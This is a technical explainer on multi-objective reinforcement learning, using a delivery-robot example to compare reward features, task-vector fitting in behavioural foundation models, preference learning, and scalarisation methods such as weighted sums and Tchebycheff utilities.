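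No choice of weights works. For one delivery to be worth more than ten steps with only the robot at the door, w₁ + w₂ must exceed 10w₁. For it to be worth more than ten steps with only the customer there, w₁ + w₂ must exceed 10w₂. Adding these inequalities gives 2(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is possible only if w₁ + w₂ is negative. If so, the agent would rather do nothing than make a delivery.

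The designer can fix this by adding the product φ₁φ₂ as a third feature with a weight of 1 and setting the other two weights to 0. This works because the reward depends on what happens within a single step. Goals that depend non-linearly on totals over a whole episode need other methods, which the next section covers. But the designer has to know which products matter, since twenty features have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size.

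At the extreme, the designer can use one feature per state, as in Dayan's successor representation, which makes any reward that depends only on the state linear in the features. But the preference vector is then no longer compact or easy to read. A warehouse with 10,000 positions and two on-off conditions has 40,000 states, so an operator who wanted to make deliveries more valuable might have to change thousands of weights consistently.

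More features can also make prediction harder. Di Ventura and colleagues divided a grid of 104 squares into blocks and used one feature per block. As the blocks became smaller, the error from rewards that the features couldn't express disappeared. But a network that predicted successor features for any weights became less accurate, and GPI with a fixed number of base policies covered the larger space of weights less well.

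When the true reward lies outside the span and the fitted reward is wrong by at most x at any step, their bound on the agent's loss of value is 2x/(1 − γ). For the deliveries, x is 1/3, so with γ = 0.9 the agent could lose up to 6.7. Even a robot that made a delivery at every step would earn only 10.

### Agents that learn their own features

Behavioural foundation models avoid the need to choose features by hand. They learn features, and a policy for every weighting of them, from recorded behaviour that contains no rewards:

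1. Train a network that turns each state into a list of d numbers. These are the features φ.
2. Train a preference-conditioned policy to maximise φ·z for many random weight vectors z.
3. When a user supplies a reward function r, calculate the reward for a sample of recorded states and find the z that fits it best.
4. Run the policy with that z, without further training.

In this field, z is called the task vector, but it has the same role as a preference vector. The usual fit is ordinary least squares, which, as Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, write it, gives

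z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

where the averages are over the sampled states. The policy is optimal if the reward lies in the span of the features and training was perfect.

Learned features may not span the rewards users will want. Some methods train features so that the distance between two states reflects the travel time between them, which suits navigation but may omit, say, whether a door is locked. When one training objective produces the features and another produces the successor features, the features' totals may be hard to predict, a problem Di Ventura and colleagues call "the curse of φ". Newer methods learn both together. One of these, the forward-backward representation, approximates how often each policy will visit each state, and can in theory represent any reward. With a limited number of dimensions, though, the approximation introduces its own errors.

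Users also cannot always calculate the reward for recorded states. For example, electricity prices and a customer's reactions become known only as the agent acts. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) update the fit after every observed reward and choose task vectors that lead the agent to states where the estimate is still uncertain. They tested this only on a small grid.

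### When the best fit produces the wrong behaviour

Least squares treats every sampled state equally. If only a handful have high rewards, a task vector can fit the thousands of ordinary states well but badly underestimate the rewards of the few that a good policy may depend on. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) therefore look for vectors that produce better behaviour, even if they fit the rewards slightly less well.

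They start from a bound on the value lost when an agent is optimal for a fitted reward r̂ instead of the true reward r:

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

Here ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest error in the fitted reward at any state, and ‖ΔM‖₁ measures how differently the two optimal policies behave. For each starting state, ‖ΔM‖₁ adds up the absolute differences in the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted, and takes the largest sum.

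The proof uses the fact that, under r̂, the agent's policy is at least as good as the policy that is optimal under the true reward r. The optimal policy's advantage under r can therefore come only from errors in r̂, and only to the extent that the two policies visit different states. The loss is zero if the fitted reward is exact, or if an inexact one still leads the agent to visit each state as much as the optimal policy does. If the two policies never visit the same states, their visits differ by 2/(1 − γ), which gives the same worst case as Di Ventura and colleagues' bound.

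The agent does not know where the optimal policy would go, so it cannot minimise ‖ΔM‖₁ directly. As a substitute, Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, divides the sampled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N. It begins with the least-squares vector and adjusts it to reduce

log Σ_G e^(−φ·z) + log Σ_N e^(φ·z) + λ × (average squared change in the fitted rewards)

The first term is large if any state in G has a low fitted reward, and the second is large if any state in N has a high one. The third keeps the fitted rewards close to those from least squares. The adjustment takes about a second and needs no new experience.

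BLS raised the success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% on one maze-navigation task with forward-backward features. The average success rate across nine navigation and manipulation tasks with the same features rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the rate on another maze fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. The average also rose with each of the four other kinds of learned features that the researchers tried. Each result comes from only three training runs.

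Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, also try to improve on the least-squares vector by searching for the task vector with the highest estimated return. They use recorded data and correct for how often each policy would visit the recorded states. In Tu and colleagues' comparison on the nine tasks, this method averaged 40.2%, about the same as least squares, but did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. Starting BLS from its task vectors raised the average to 44.3%.

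Another experiment suggests that the fit can be a bigger obstacle than the policy. Tu and colleagues used another kind of learned feature and trained models for the first maze with different numbers of features, keeping the number of reward samples fixed.

| Number of features | Success with least squares | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
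| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

Both methods use the same trained policy in each row. With 500 features, the policy could solve the maze about 80% of the time, but least squares rarely found a task vector that made it do so. One likely reason is that least squares had to estimate many more weights from the same number of samples.

However, BLS cannot correct for a reward that is far outside the span. In the delivery example, least squares already ranks the four cases sensibly, with a successful delivery at the top. The agent still waits outside empty houses, because many small undeserved rewards add up to more than one large deserved reward. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they observed a link between ranking rewards correctly and behaving well, but that it is not guaranteed. The best value of λ also depends on the task. A small λ works better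 for sparse rewards and a large one for dense rewards.

### What a person can still read and adjust

The numbers in a learned task vector are as hard to interpret as the personal weight vectors in the previous section. Adjusting them at random is also unlikely to achieve much. Bendib and colleagues study how much the expected return varies between policies when the task vector has length one and a random direction. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the policies' feature totals along their principal directions, the average variance of the return is

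(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

Suppose an agent's possible behaviours differ in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, but the model has 100 features. A random task vector then produces rewards with an average variance of 0.05, compared with 1 for a vector along one of the five directions, so most random vectors give good and bad behaviour nearly the same reward.

Bendib and colleagues use this result to improve training by replacing random task vectors with ones based on recorded behaviour. They add up the discounted features along a stretch of a recording and scale the total to length one. The change improved performance on new tasks by an average of 20%. The method also suggests a usable control. An operator could choose a recording of the robot moving slowly, compute its vector and add some of it to the current task vector. The features would still be unnamed, but the operator would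 know which behaviour the adjustment came from. The effect would need testing, because the features in a recording reflect everything the robot was doing, not only its speed.

The fitted reward is easier to inspect than the task vector. Bagot and colleagues display φ·z as colours on a map of their grid, so a person can see which places the agent should seek or avoid. Comparing this map with one of the intended reward shows where the fit is poor, such as the reward of 1/3 at empty houses in the delivery example. But if the intended reward omits spills, the two maps can match even though both are wrong.

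Bagot and colleagues also test interpretable features. They divide the grid into regions and use one feature for each, so each weight is the reward for being in that region. These weights are easy to adjust, but they cannot represent differences in reward within a region.

### Errors in rewards learned from comparisons

When nobody can write down a reward, an agent can learn one from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Even if the features span what people want, the agent can misinterpret the choices and learn the wrong weights.

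Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examine the usual assumption that people prefer whichever clip contains more reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips contain a reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is the value the robot loses by not acting optimally. For deterministic moves,

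regret = best value at the start − (reward in the clip + best value at the end)

The clip towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The clip away from it has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip about 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices made according to regret are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also prove that the usual model lacks this guarantee in several settings, such as when each clip has only one step. In a grid world, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. When moves are deterministic, the two models agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, so showing people complete runs from the same start can avoid the problem.

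Comparisons become harder to interpret when people have several aims. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two runs are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other is safer. The paper assumes that each aim is a weighted sum of known features, so the agent has to learn one weight vector per aim. In the paper's model, the chance of each answer depends on the difference between the runs, summed over the aims, and on how unevenly that difference is spread across the aims.

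Their bound on the error in the predicted answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound also grows with the number of features. If the model cannot reproduce people's true answers, for instance because a relevant feature is missing, some error can remain no matter how much data the agent collects.

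The bound assumes that training finds the best possible fit. Drago and colleagues prove that incomparable answers make the fitting problem non-convex, so training may stop at a local optimum. The bound then has an extra term, which grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data.

Even a model that predicts people's answers perfectly would not determine the weights. The model has a parameter for how readily conflicts between the aims lead people to answer "incomparable", and a designer cannot use the data to separate the effect of this parameter from the size of the conflicts. A designer who sets the parameter to twice its true value will learn rewards in which the differences between the aims are half their true size. The table applies this error to the delivery robot's original routes, without the spills.

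| Route | True totals | Learned totals | Learned value with all the weight on parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| B | (0, 1.0) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 |
| C | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The robot takes route C even when the operator puts all the weight on parcels. Moving the weight on parcels from 0 to 1 with the learned rewards has the same effect as moving it from 0.25 to 0.75 with the true ones, so the robot never takes A or B. Under Drago and colleagues' guarantee for two aims, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true rewards. The robot's behavior is consistent with this, because the guarantee doesn't require the two weightings to be the same or every good policy to remain available.

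The comparisons also cannot show which learned aim is which. With two aims, the labels may be swapped, so a control marked "parcels" might adjust energy. With three or more, infinitely many blends of the aims predict the same answers. For example, a run with true totals of (1, 0, 0) could have learned totals of (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which have the same sum and variance.

None of these errors changes which policy is best at equal weights, because the comparisons determine the sum of the aims. An operator who wants to adjust the aims separately needs more information. Some other methods get it by asking people to judge each aim on its own, which requires more questions but shows which control belongs to which aim.

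## Trade-offs that no choice of weights selects

Even if the features cover everything the owner cares about, maximizing a weighted sum of their totals can exclude a reasonable compromise. To show this, we can replace the delivery robot's route C with a weaker compromise, C′, with a total of 0.4 on each feature.

| Route | Parcels delivered | Energy saved | Value at weights (w₁, 1 − w₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
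| A | 1.0 | 0 | w₁ |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 1 − w₁ |
| C′ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Route C′ is Pareto-optimal among the three, because neither of the others does at least as well on both features and better on one. But no weights select it. The two weights sum to one, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and the route that specialises in that feature scores at least 0.5. (Equal negative weights would select C′, but only because they reward the robot for collecting as little as possible.)

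### Averages and single trips

An owner who looks only at monthly averages does not need C′, because the robot can toss a coin before each trip to choose between A and B. Its expected totals are then (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than those of C′ on both features.

An owner who needs both features on every trip would prefer C′. Each randomised trip gives either (1.0, 0) or (0, 1.0), so the lower of the two totals is always 0, compared with 0.4 on C′. This assumes that C′ gives the same totals on every trip. If its parcel total of 0.4 came from delivering a parcel on only four trips out of ten, C′ would also leave the owner with no parcel on most trips.

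A utility function u turns a set of totals into one score. This owner's utility is the lower of the two totals. When outcomes are random, there are two ways to apply it:

utility of expected totals = u(E[totals])

expected utility of totals = E[u(totals)]

Researchers call these the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR). They recommend different policies here:

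| Policy | Utility of expected totals | Expected utility of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | 0 | 0 |
| Always C′ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0 |

If u is a weighted sum, the two are always equal, as the first section showed. With any other utility, the designer has to choose. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who trades off time, cost and comfort. The commuter might want a good balance over the year or on each journey, and these aims call for different methods.

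The same disagreement arises when the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the totals instead of the lowest total. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses this utility, which ranks guaranteed outcomes by the product of their totals. Its agent has three actions, and the reported results fit totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). A weighted sum is highest for one of the extreme actions, which have a product of 9. The expected utility is highest for the middle action, which has a product of 16. The utility of expected totals is highest for a coin toss between the extremes, which has expected totals of (5, 5) and a product of 25.

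Randomising can improve the utility of expected totals, but not expected utility. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, so it can't exceed the utility of the better one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that, in problems with a single decision, at least one of the best policies under expected utility is therefore deterministic.

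C′ can therefore be the right choice for someone even though the coin toss beats it on both averages. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend Pareto-optimality to such cases by comparing the whole distribution of each policy's returns. They argue that these distributions matter particularly in applications such as autonomous driving.

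### Why good averages appear only as ties

If the robot may randomise and its owner cares only about averages, each Pareto-optimal policy is a best choice under some set of weights, because the achievable expected totals form a polytope with no dents, as an earlier section explained. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same result differently, by analysing small changes to a policy.

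Their own example shows what happens without randomisation. An agent has two states and two actions, and is equally likely to be in either state next, whatever it does. Working out the totals from the first state gives four deterministic policies:

| Totals | Weights that select the policy |
|---|---|
| (4, 8.5) | w₁ below 1/6 |
| (6.5, 8) | w₁ between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| (12.5, 2) | w₁ above 1/2 |
| (10, 2.5) | None |

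The last policy is this problem's C′. No other deterministic policy beats it on both features, but an agent that randomises can average (10, 4.5). In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic.

Even when randomisation produces the policy the owner wants, the weights may not single it out. Suppose the owner wants the robot to average 0.5 on each feature. The coin toss is a best choice only at equal weights, and even there it ties with the corners, as does any point partway along a side of the polytope. Lu and colleagues point out that an algorithm may then return any of the tied policies, such as taking A on every trip. If the weight on parcels rises to 0.501, taking A every time becomes the only best choice.

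They fix this by adding a strongly concave bonus to the reward, in practice the entropy bonus that an earlier section used to smooth the robot's switches. The bonus rounds off the flat sides, so each weight vector has a single best point, which moves continuously as the weights change. The bonus also biases the result. If the weights are equal and the robot chooses its route by a softmax with a temperature of 0.1, it takes A and B 42% of the time each and C′ 16% of the time, for average totals of 0.48 instead of 0.5.

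In tests on four simulated bodies, this method did better than two earlier ones that used weighted sums without the bonus, and its results varied less between training runs. On a one-legged hopping robot, a moderate bonus made training faster and steadier, but the largest one lowered the final performance. All the test weights were within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, so the tests provide little evidence about extreme preferences.

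### Minimising the largest weighted shortfall

A different approach is to stop adding up the features. Tchebycheff scalarisation (some authors write "Chebyshev") sets an ideal value Iᵢ for each feature, at least as high as the best achievable total. It then chooses the policy with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ)

Each term is a weighted shortfall, and only the largest one counts. With ideal values of 1 and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both A and B, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for C′. If the robot is not allowed to randomise, it chooses C′ whenever the weight on parcels is between 0.375 and 0.625.

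But if the robot may randomise and the formula uses its expected totals, the coin toss has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25 and beats C′. The formula therefore does not settle the disagreement between the two owners. An owner who cares about single trips has to apply the formula to each trip's totals and average the results.

Tchebycheff scalarisation solves the problem of ties for the owner who cares about averages. If the robot takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected totals are (p, 1 − p), and its weighted shortfalls are w₁(1 − p) and (1 − w₁)p. The larger shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at p = w₁. A weight of 0.7 on parcels therefore produces average totals of (0.7, 0.3). Qiu and colleagues illustrate the same advantage with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2).

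However, the weights now set the relative shortfalls the owner will tolerate, instead of how much energy a parcel is worth. With weights of 0.7 for parcels and 0.3 for energy, the owner will tolerate a shortfall in energy 7/3 times as large as a shortfall in parcels. The result also depends on the ideal values, which the agent usually has to estimate.

Counting only the largest weighted shortfall can also permit a needlessly worse action. In another example from Qiu and colleagues, one action gives (0.8, 0.7) and another gives (0.8, 0.2), and no available action gives more than 0.8 on the first feature or 0.7 on the second. Suppose the ideal values are 0.9 and 0.8, and the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Both actions have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.095, from the first feature, so the formula scores them equally even though the second action is worse on the second feature and no better on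 the first.

### Making the outcome vary continuously

Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation removes such ties by giving every shortfall some influence. The agent maximises

u(v) = −τ log Σᵢ e^(wᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ)/τ)

where τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Tchebycheff formula. As τ grows, it ranks policies more and more like a weighted sum, as *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* points out. Too much smoothing therefore brings back the original problem. With equal weights and no randomising, the robot takes C′ only if τ is below about 0.6.

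Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove three results for this utility when the agent may randomise and applies it to expected totals:

- Each vector of positive weights has exactly one best set of expected totals, and it is Pareto-optimal.
- Every Pareto-optimal set of expected totals is the best one for some positive weights.
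- If every weight stays above a fixed minimum, the expected totals change by at most a constant times the change in the weights.

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. They concern the totals, which may be the same for different policies.

For the robot, the best mixture has a simple formula. Setting the derivative of u with respect to p to zero gives

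p = w₁ + τ log(w₁/(1 − w₁))

with p held between 0 and 1. The table shows how often the robot takes route A.

| Weight on parcels | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | Smooth, τ = 0.1 | Smooth, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 45% | 43% | 25% |
| 0.50 | Any | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 55% | 57% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 60% | 64% | 100% |

The result is continuous at any τ above zero, but it can still change sharply over a narrow range of weights. With τ = 1, nearly the whole change from B to A happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. An operator who wants a usable control therefore needs a fairly small τ as well as guaranteed continuity.

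The main difficulty is in training. With a weighted sum, an agent can judge each step by its own reward, but with a nonlinear utility of expected totals, the value of one more parcel depends on how many parcels the policy delivers overall. Single trips also give misleading estimates. The coin-tossing robot's lowest total is 0 on every trip, so averaging that figure over more trips still gives 0, although the lowest expected total is 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues list the lack of unbiased estimates from direct sampling as a drawback of the approach.

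Kubo and colleagues handle this with temporary weights. They compute how much a small increase in each expected total would raise u, train briefly on a weighted sum with those numbers as weights, and repeat. Suppose the owner has set equal weights with τ = 0.1, and the robot currently takes A on 90% of trips. The temporary weights are then 2% for parcels and 98% for energy. A robot that fully optimised this sum would switch to B on every trip, and the next round would send it back to A. The method therefore penalises each new policy for moving far from the last one. In problems small enough for exact calculation, the remaining loss in utility after k rounds is at most proportional to 1/k.

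They also built a neural-network version, to which the proofs don't apply, and compared it with five other methods on eight standard tasks with discrete actions. It had the best average rank for hypervolume, at 1.75, with the next method at 3.00. It also ranked best for expected utility, but its lead was well within the uncertainty (3.12 against 3.38). Neither score measures whether behaviour follows the weights, so the practical benefit for control is less certain than the theory implies.

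*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* takes a related approach to maximizing the lowest expected total. Its algorithm searches for the weights that minimize the best weighted value. For the robot, the best weighted value is the larger of w₁ and 1 − w₁, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at equal weights. The lowest expected total of the coin toss is also 0.5. The best weighted value is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. However, A and B tie at these weights, so the agent still needs to find the right mixture of them.

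### Utilities of where the agent spends its time

Some goals depend on the pattern of an agent's visits to different states rather than on a few totals. For example, a patrol robot might have to divide its time evenly between two corridors. Fixed rewards for being in each corridor can't guarantee an even split. If one reward is higher, the robot earns the most by staying in that corridor, and if they are equal, every division of time earns the same total.

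Concave utility reinforcement learning maximises a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. A weighted sum of features is the special case in which this function is linear. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) lists other cases, including matching an expert's visit frequencies, exploring as evenly as possible and penalising visits to certain states beyond set limits.

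Their algorithm also replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the current policy. For the patrol robot, the utility could be the sum of the logarithms of the shares of time it spends in the two corridors. If the robot spends 80% of its time in the first corridor, the rewards are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the first and 1/0.2 = 5 for the second. As the shares become equal, both rewards approach 2.

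To compute these rewards, the agent must estimate how often it visits every state, which is much harder than estimating a few totals. Lin and colleagues make this manageable by assuming that a short list of known features determines how the environment changes. If the algorithm collects new runs for every update, the number it needs grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable loss in utility, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many runs. Reusing old runs reduces this growth to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the kind of policy, so halving ε takes four times as many. Learning from an ordinary reward in the same setting has the same dependence on ε.

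This kind of utility still cannot express a requirement about single trips. Suppose one robot chooses a corridor by coin toss and stays there for the whole trip. A second robot chooses its starting corridor the same way but switches to the other halfway through. At every moment, each robot is equally likely to be in either corridor, so the two have the same utility, even though only the second visits both corridors on each trip.

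### A comparison on problems without randomising

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested which trade-offs can be found by varying the weights when the learned policies are deterministic. They used Q-learning, a standard table-based learner, with a weighted sum and again with Chebyshev scalarisation. For each, they trained a separate agent at every weighting in steps of about 0.1 and averaged the results over ten repetitions. A third method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights. For each action, it stores the reward totals that no other known totals beat, so it learns many trade-offs in one run.

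One test used a concave version of Deep Sea Treasure. In the version described earlier, training at well-chosen weights found all ten best trade-offs. In the concave version, no choice of weights selects any of the eight treasures between the nearest and the farthest, just as none selects C′.

| Method | Best trade-offs found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 11 weightings | 2 | 777.7 |
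| Chebyshev, 11 weightings | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| All ten trade-offs | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest treasures, as the theory predicts. Its hypervolume was still 97% of the ideal, so a designer who checked only that score would hardly notice the eight missing options.

How much those options matter depends on the owner. One treasure that Chebyshev scalarisation found has a discounted value of 1.96 and a time penalty of 4.1. An agent that went to the farthest treasure on 41% of trips and to the nearest on the rest would have the same average time penalty and collect an average of 8.1. An owner who cares about averages therefore doesn't need the treasure worth 1.96, but one who must limit the time of every trip might.

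With the right weights, Chebyshev scalarisation can favour any of the ten treasures, but it did much worse than this allows. The coarse grid of weights may have left out those that favour some treasures. Another likely reason is that the learner scored each action only by the totals it expected from then on, ignoring what it had already collected or spent, so it could start towards one compromise and change course partway. Both scalarised methods also found some trade-offs early in training and later lost them.

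The ranking reversed in a second test, a four-room grid with three classes of object to collect. The weighted sum had a hypervolume of 71.4 and found 12 trade-offs, while Chebyshev scalarisation had 49.0 and found 9 (the paper's text gives 14 and 11). Both methods used 64 weightings, so most of the training runs were redundant. This environment had too many states for Pareto Q-learning, and nobody knows its full set of best trade-offs. A designer who expects compromises like C′ cannot assume that switching to Chebyshev scalarisation will find more of them.

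### Judging each trip by its own totals

To maximise expected utility, an agent has to take account of the rewards it has already collected. Suppose its utility is the product of two reward totals, and its last action can add (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). If it starts from (0, 0), the products are 9, 16 and 9, so it should choose the second option. If its surroundings are the same but it already has (2, 0), the products are 11, 24 and 27, so it should choose the third.

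Kim and colleagues solve this by adding the time and the totals so far to the agent's state. The reward for an action is then the change in utility that it causes:

reward = F(totals so far + new features) − F(totals so far)

where F is the utility of a single run. If F is the product of parcels and energy, delivering the first parcel earns nothing while the energy total is zero. Saving one unit of energy afterwards earns 1, but the same saving would earn nothing if the robot had not delivered a parcel. Over a whole run of fixed length, without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the run, so the agent can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

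In a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers and one feature per group, the agent that maximised expected utility served both groups in every episode. The agent that maximised the utility of expected totals served only one group per episode and balanced the groups across episodes. Once the taxi had served the first group three times, the expected-utility agent switched to the second group, while the other agent kept serving the first. In a maze with three goals, the expected-utility agent had lower average returns, but its returns varied much less from run to run.

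A designer can also combine the two kinds of utility as G(E[F(totals)]), where F scores each run and G scores the averages of those results. For a simulated four-legged robot, Kim and colleagues chose an F that favours going far in one of two directions and a G that favours balance between the two. The robot went in one direction on each run and divided its runs between the two directions.

Including the totals so far in the state makes the set of states much larger, because the totals can take many values and each extra feature adds another dimension. The method learns from recorded data, which must include enough examples of each situation at different totals. Where the data do not cover a combination of situation and totals, the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour and may miss the best policy.

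### Setting limits instead of weights

An owner who says "both features on every trip" may mean that energy must not fall below some level. The robot can then maximise parcels subject to a limit, such as an energy total of at least 0.4. If the limit applies to every trip, only B and C′ meet it, and the robot chooses C′ because it delivers more parcels. No weights could select C′, but the limit does, and the owner doesn't have to decide how much energy a parcel is worth.

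If the limit applies to the average, the best policy is to take A on 60% of trips and B on 40%, for expected totals of (0.6, 0.4). The limit still implies equal weights, because each extra unit of energy along the line between A and B means one fewer parcel. A and B tie at those weights, so the limit determines the mixture.

Limits can also cause jumps. If the owner raises the limit from 0.4 to 0.45, a robot that must meet it on every trip can no longer use C′ and has to take B, so its parcel total falls from 0.4 to 0. If the robot only has to meet the limit on average, its parcel total falls only from 0.6 to 0.55. If no policy can meet the limit, the robot has none to choose, whereas a weighted sum always ranks the options.

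A softer alternative is a penalty that grows steeply near the limit. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to cover ground efficiently. With most of the emphasis on saving energy, it adopted a crouched gait and fell in 21.3% of episodes. They added a utility that dropped sharply if the robot spent too little of the run with its torso well above the height that counts as a fall, which cut the rate to 1.7%.

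Limits can also be combined with weights. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation only to policies that meet safety limits. Adjusting the weights can still produce every Pareto-optimal trade-off among the safe policies, but no setting can break a safety limit to improve another feature. The designer has to decide in advance which features to limit and where to set each limit.

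## Goals whose weights must change with circumstances or history

A fixed preference vector gives each unit of a feature the same worth at every step, but many goals need the weights to change during the run. For example, a customer who ordered one parcel has no use for a second. A designer can train a second learner to change the weights, but the agent still can't achieve some goals unless it also remembers more or predicts more.

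### Feeding an agent that can eat too much

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, tested a second learner of this kind on a foraging task in which an agent moves around a 12-by-12 grid and picks up food. One type of food contains a unit of nutrient 1, another a unit of nutrient 2, and a third a unit of each. The agent's level of each nutrient falls by 0.05 per step. When the agent eats, its reward is the amount of each nutrient in the food multiplied by how desirable that nutrient is at its current level.

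In one version of the task, nutrient 1 has a desirability of 1 up to a level of 10, and −1 above that. Nutrient 2 has a desirability of 5 between levels of 5 and 15, and −1 outside that range. The table gives the reward for eating each type of food at four pairs of levels.

| Levels of nutrients 1 and 2 | Food with nutrient 1 | Food with nutrient 2 | Food with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
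| 12 and 10 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 and 20 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 12 and 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the features are the nutrients gained, the desirabilities are the weights. The weight on nutrient 1 must be positive in the first row and negative in the second, so no fixed vector suits both rows.

Copying the current desirabilities into the preference vector would not be enough either. Suppose the level of nutrient 2 is 2. Its desirability is −1, so an agent with that weight would avoid it. But if the agent eats three units anyway, at a cost of 3 points, every further unit earns 5 until the level reaches 15 (ignoring the slow decline). The agent therefore needs weights that take account of later rewards, and these are what the second learner finds:

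1. The researchers train two base policies, one to seek each nutrient, and learn successor features for both. Each policy stops after eating one item.
2. The second learner observes the grid and both nutrient levels, and picks a weight of −1, 0 or 1 for each nutrient. Leaving out (0, 0), it has eight vectors to choose from.
3. GPI controls the agent under those weights until the behaviour ends, normally when the agent eats something. The second learner then picks again.

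The second learner uses ordinary Q-learning, with the eight vectors as its actions. With five nutrients, it would choose among 242 vectors but need only five base policies.

### What the choice of weights added

Barreto and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One used Q-learning to choose each move directly. The other used a second learner that could choose between the two base policies but not combine them. The ranking of these two agents depended heavily on the desirability ranges. The agent with all eight vectors matched or beat both in every version of the task. It started with an advantage over plain Q-learning because its base policies had already trained for five million steps, although the researchers thought a tenth of that training would have been enough.

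They also tried four simpler versions, adding one combined vector at a time to the two base policies.

| Desirability | Result with the two base policies alone | Added weights that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Both nutrients always good | Good, and quick to learn | None needed |
| Nutrient 1 always good, nutrient 2 always bad | Limited, because the agent also ate food containing nutrient 2 | (1, −1) |
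| Nutrient 1 always good, nutrient 2 good up to a level of 5 | Limited in the same way once nutrient 2 was too high | (1, −1) |
| Both good up to a limit | Very poor | (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) |

In the last version, an agent with only the base policies could only eat, so it kept both levels in the harmful range. Being able to avoid food made a large difference, even though neither base policy had been trained to do so. Plain Q-learning did about as well here as the agent with combined weights. The agent learned more slowly when offered all eight vectors than when offered only the useful ones, but it usually reached the best performance without being told which it needed.

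### Adding base policies only when needed

In the foraging task, the researchers chose the base policies by hand. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) chooses them automatically and, as noted earlier, needs no more of them than a convex coverage set. The second learner takes the operator's weights w and the current state, and outputs a vector z, which GPI uses instead of w to choose the next action. If z always equals w, the method reduces to ordinary GPI.

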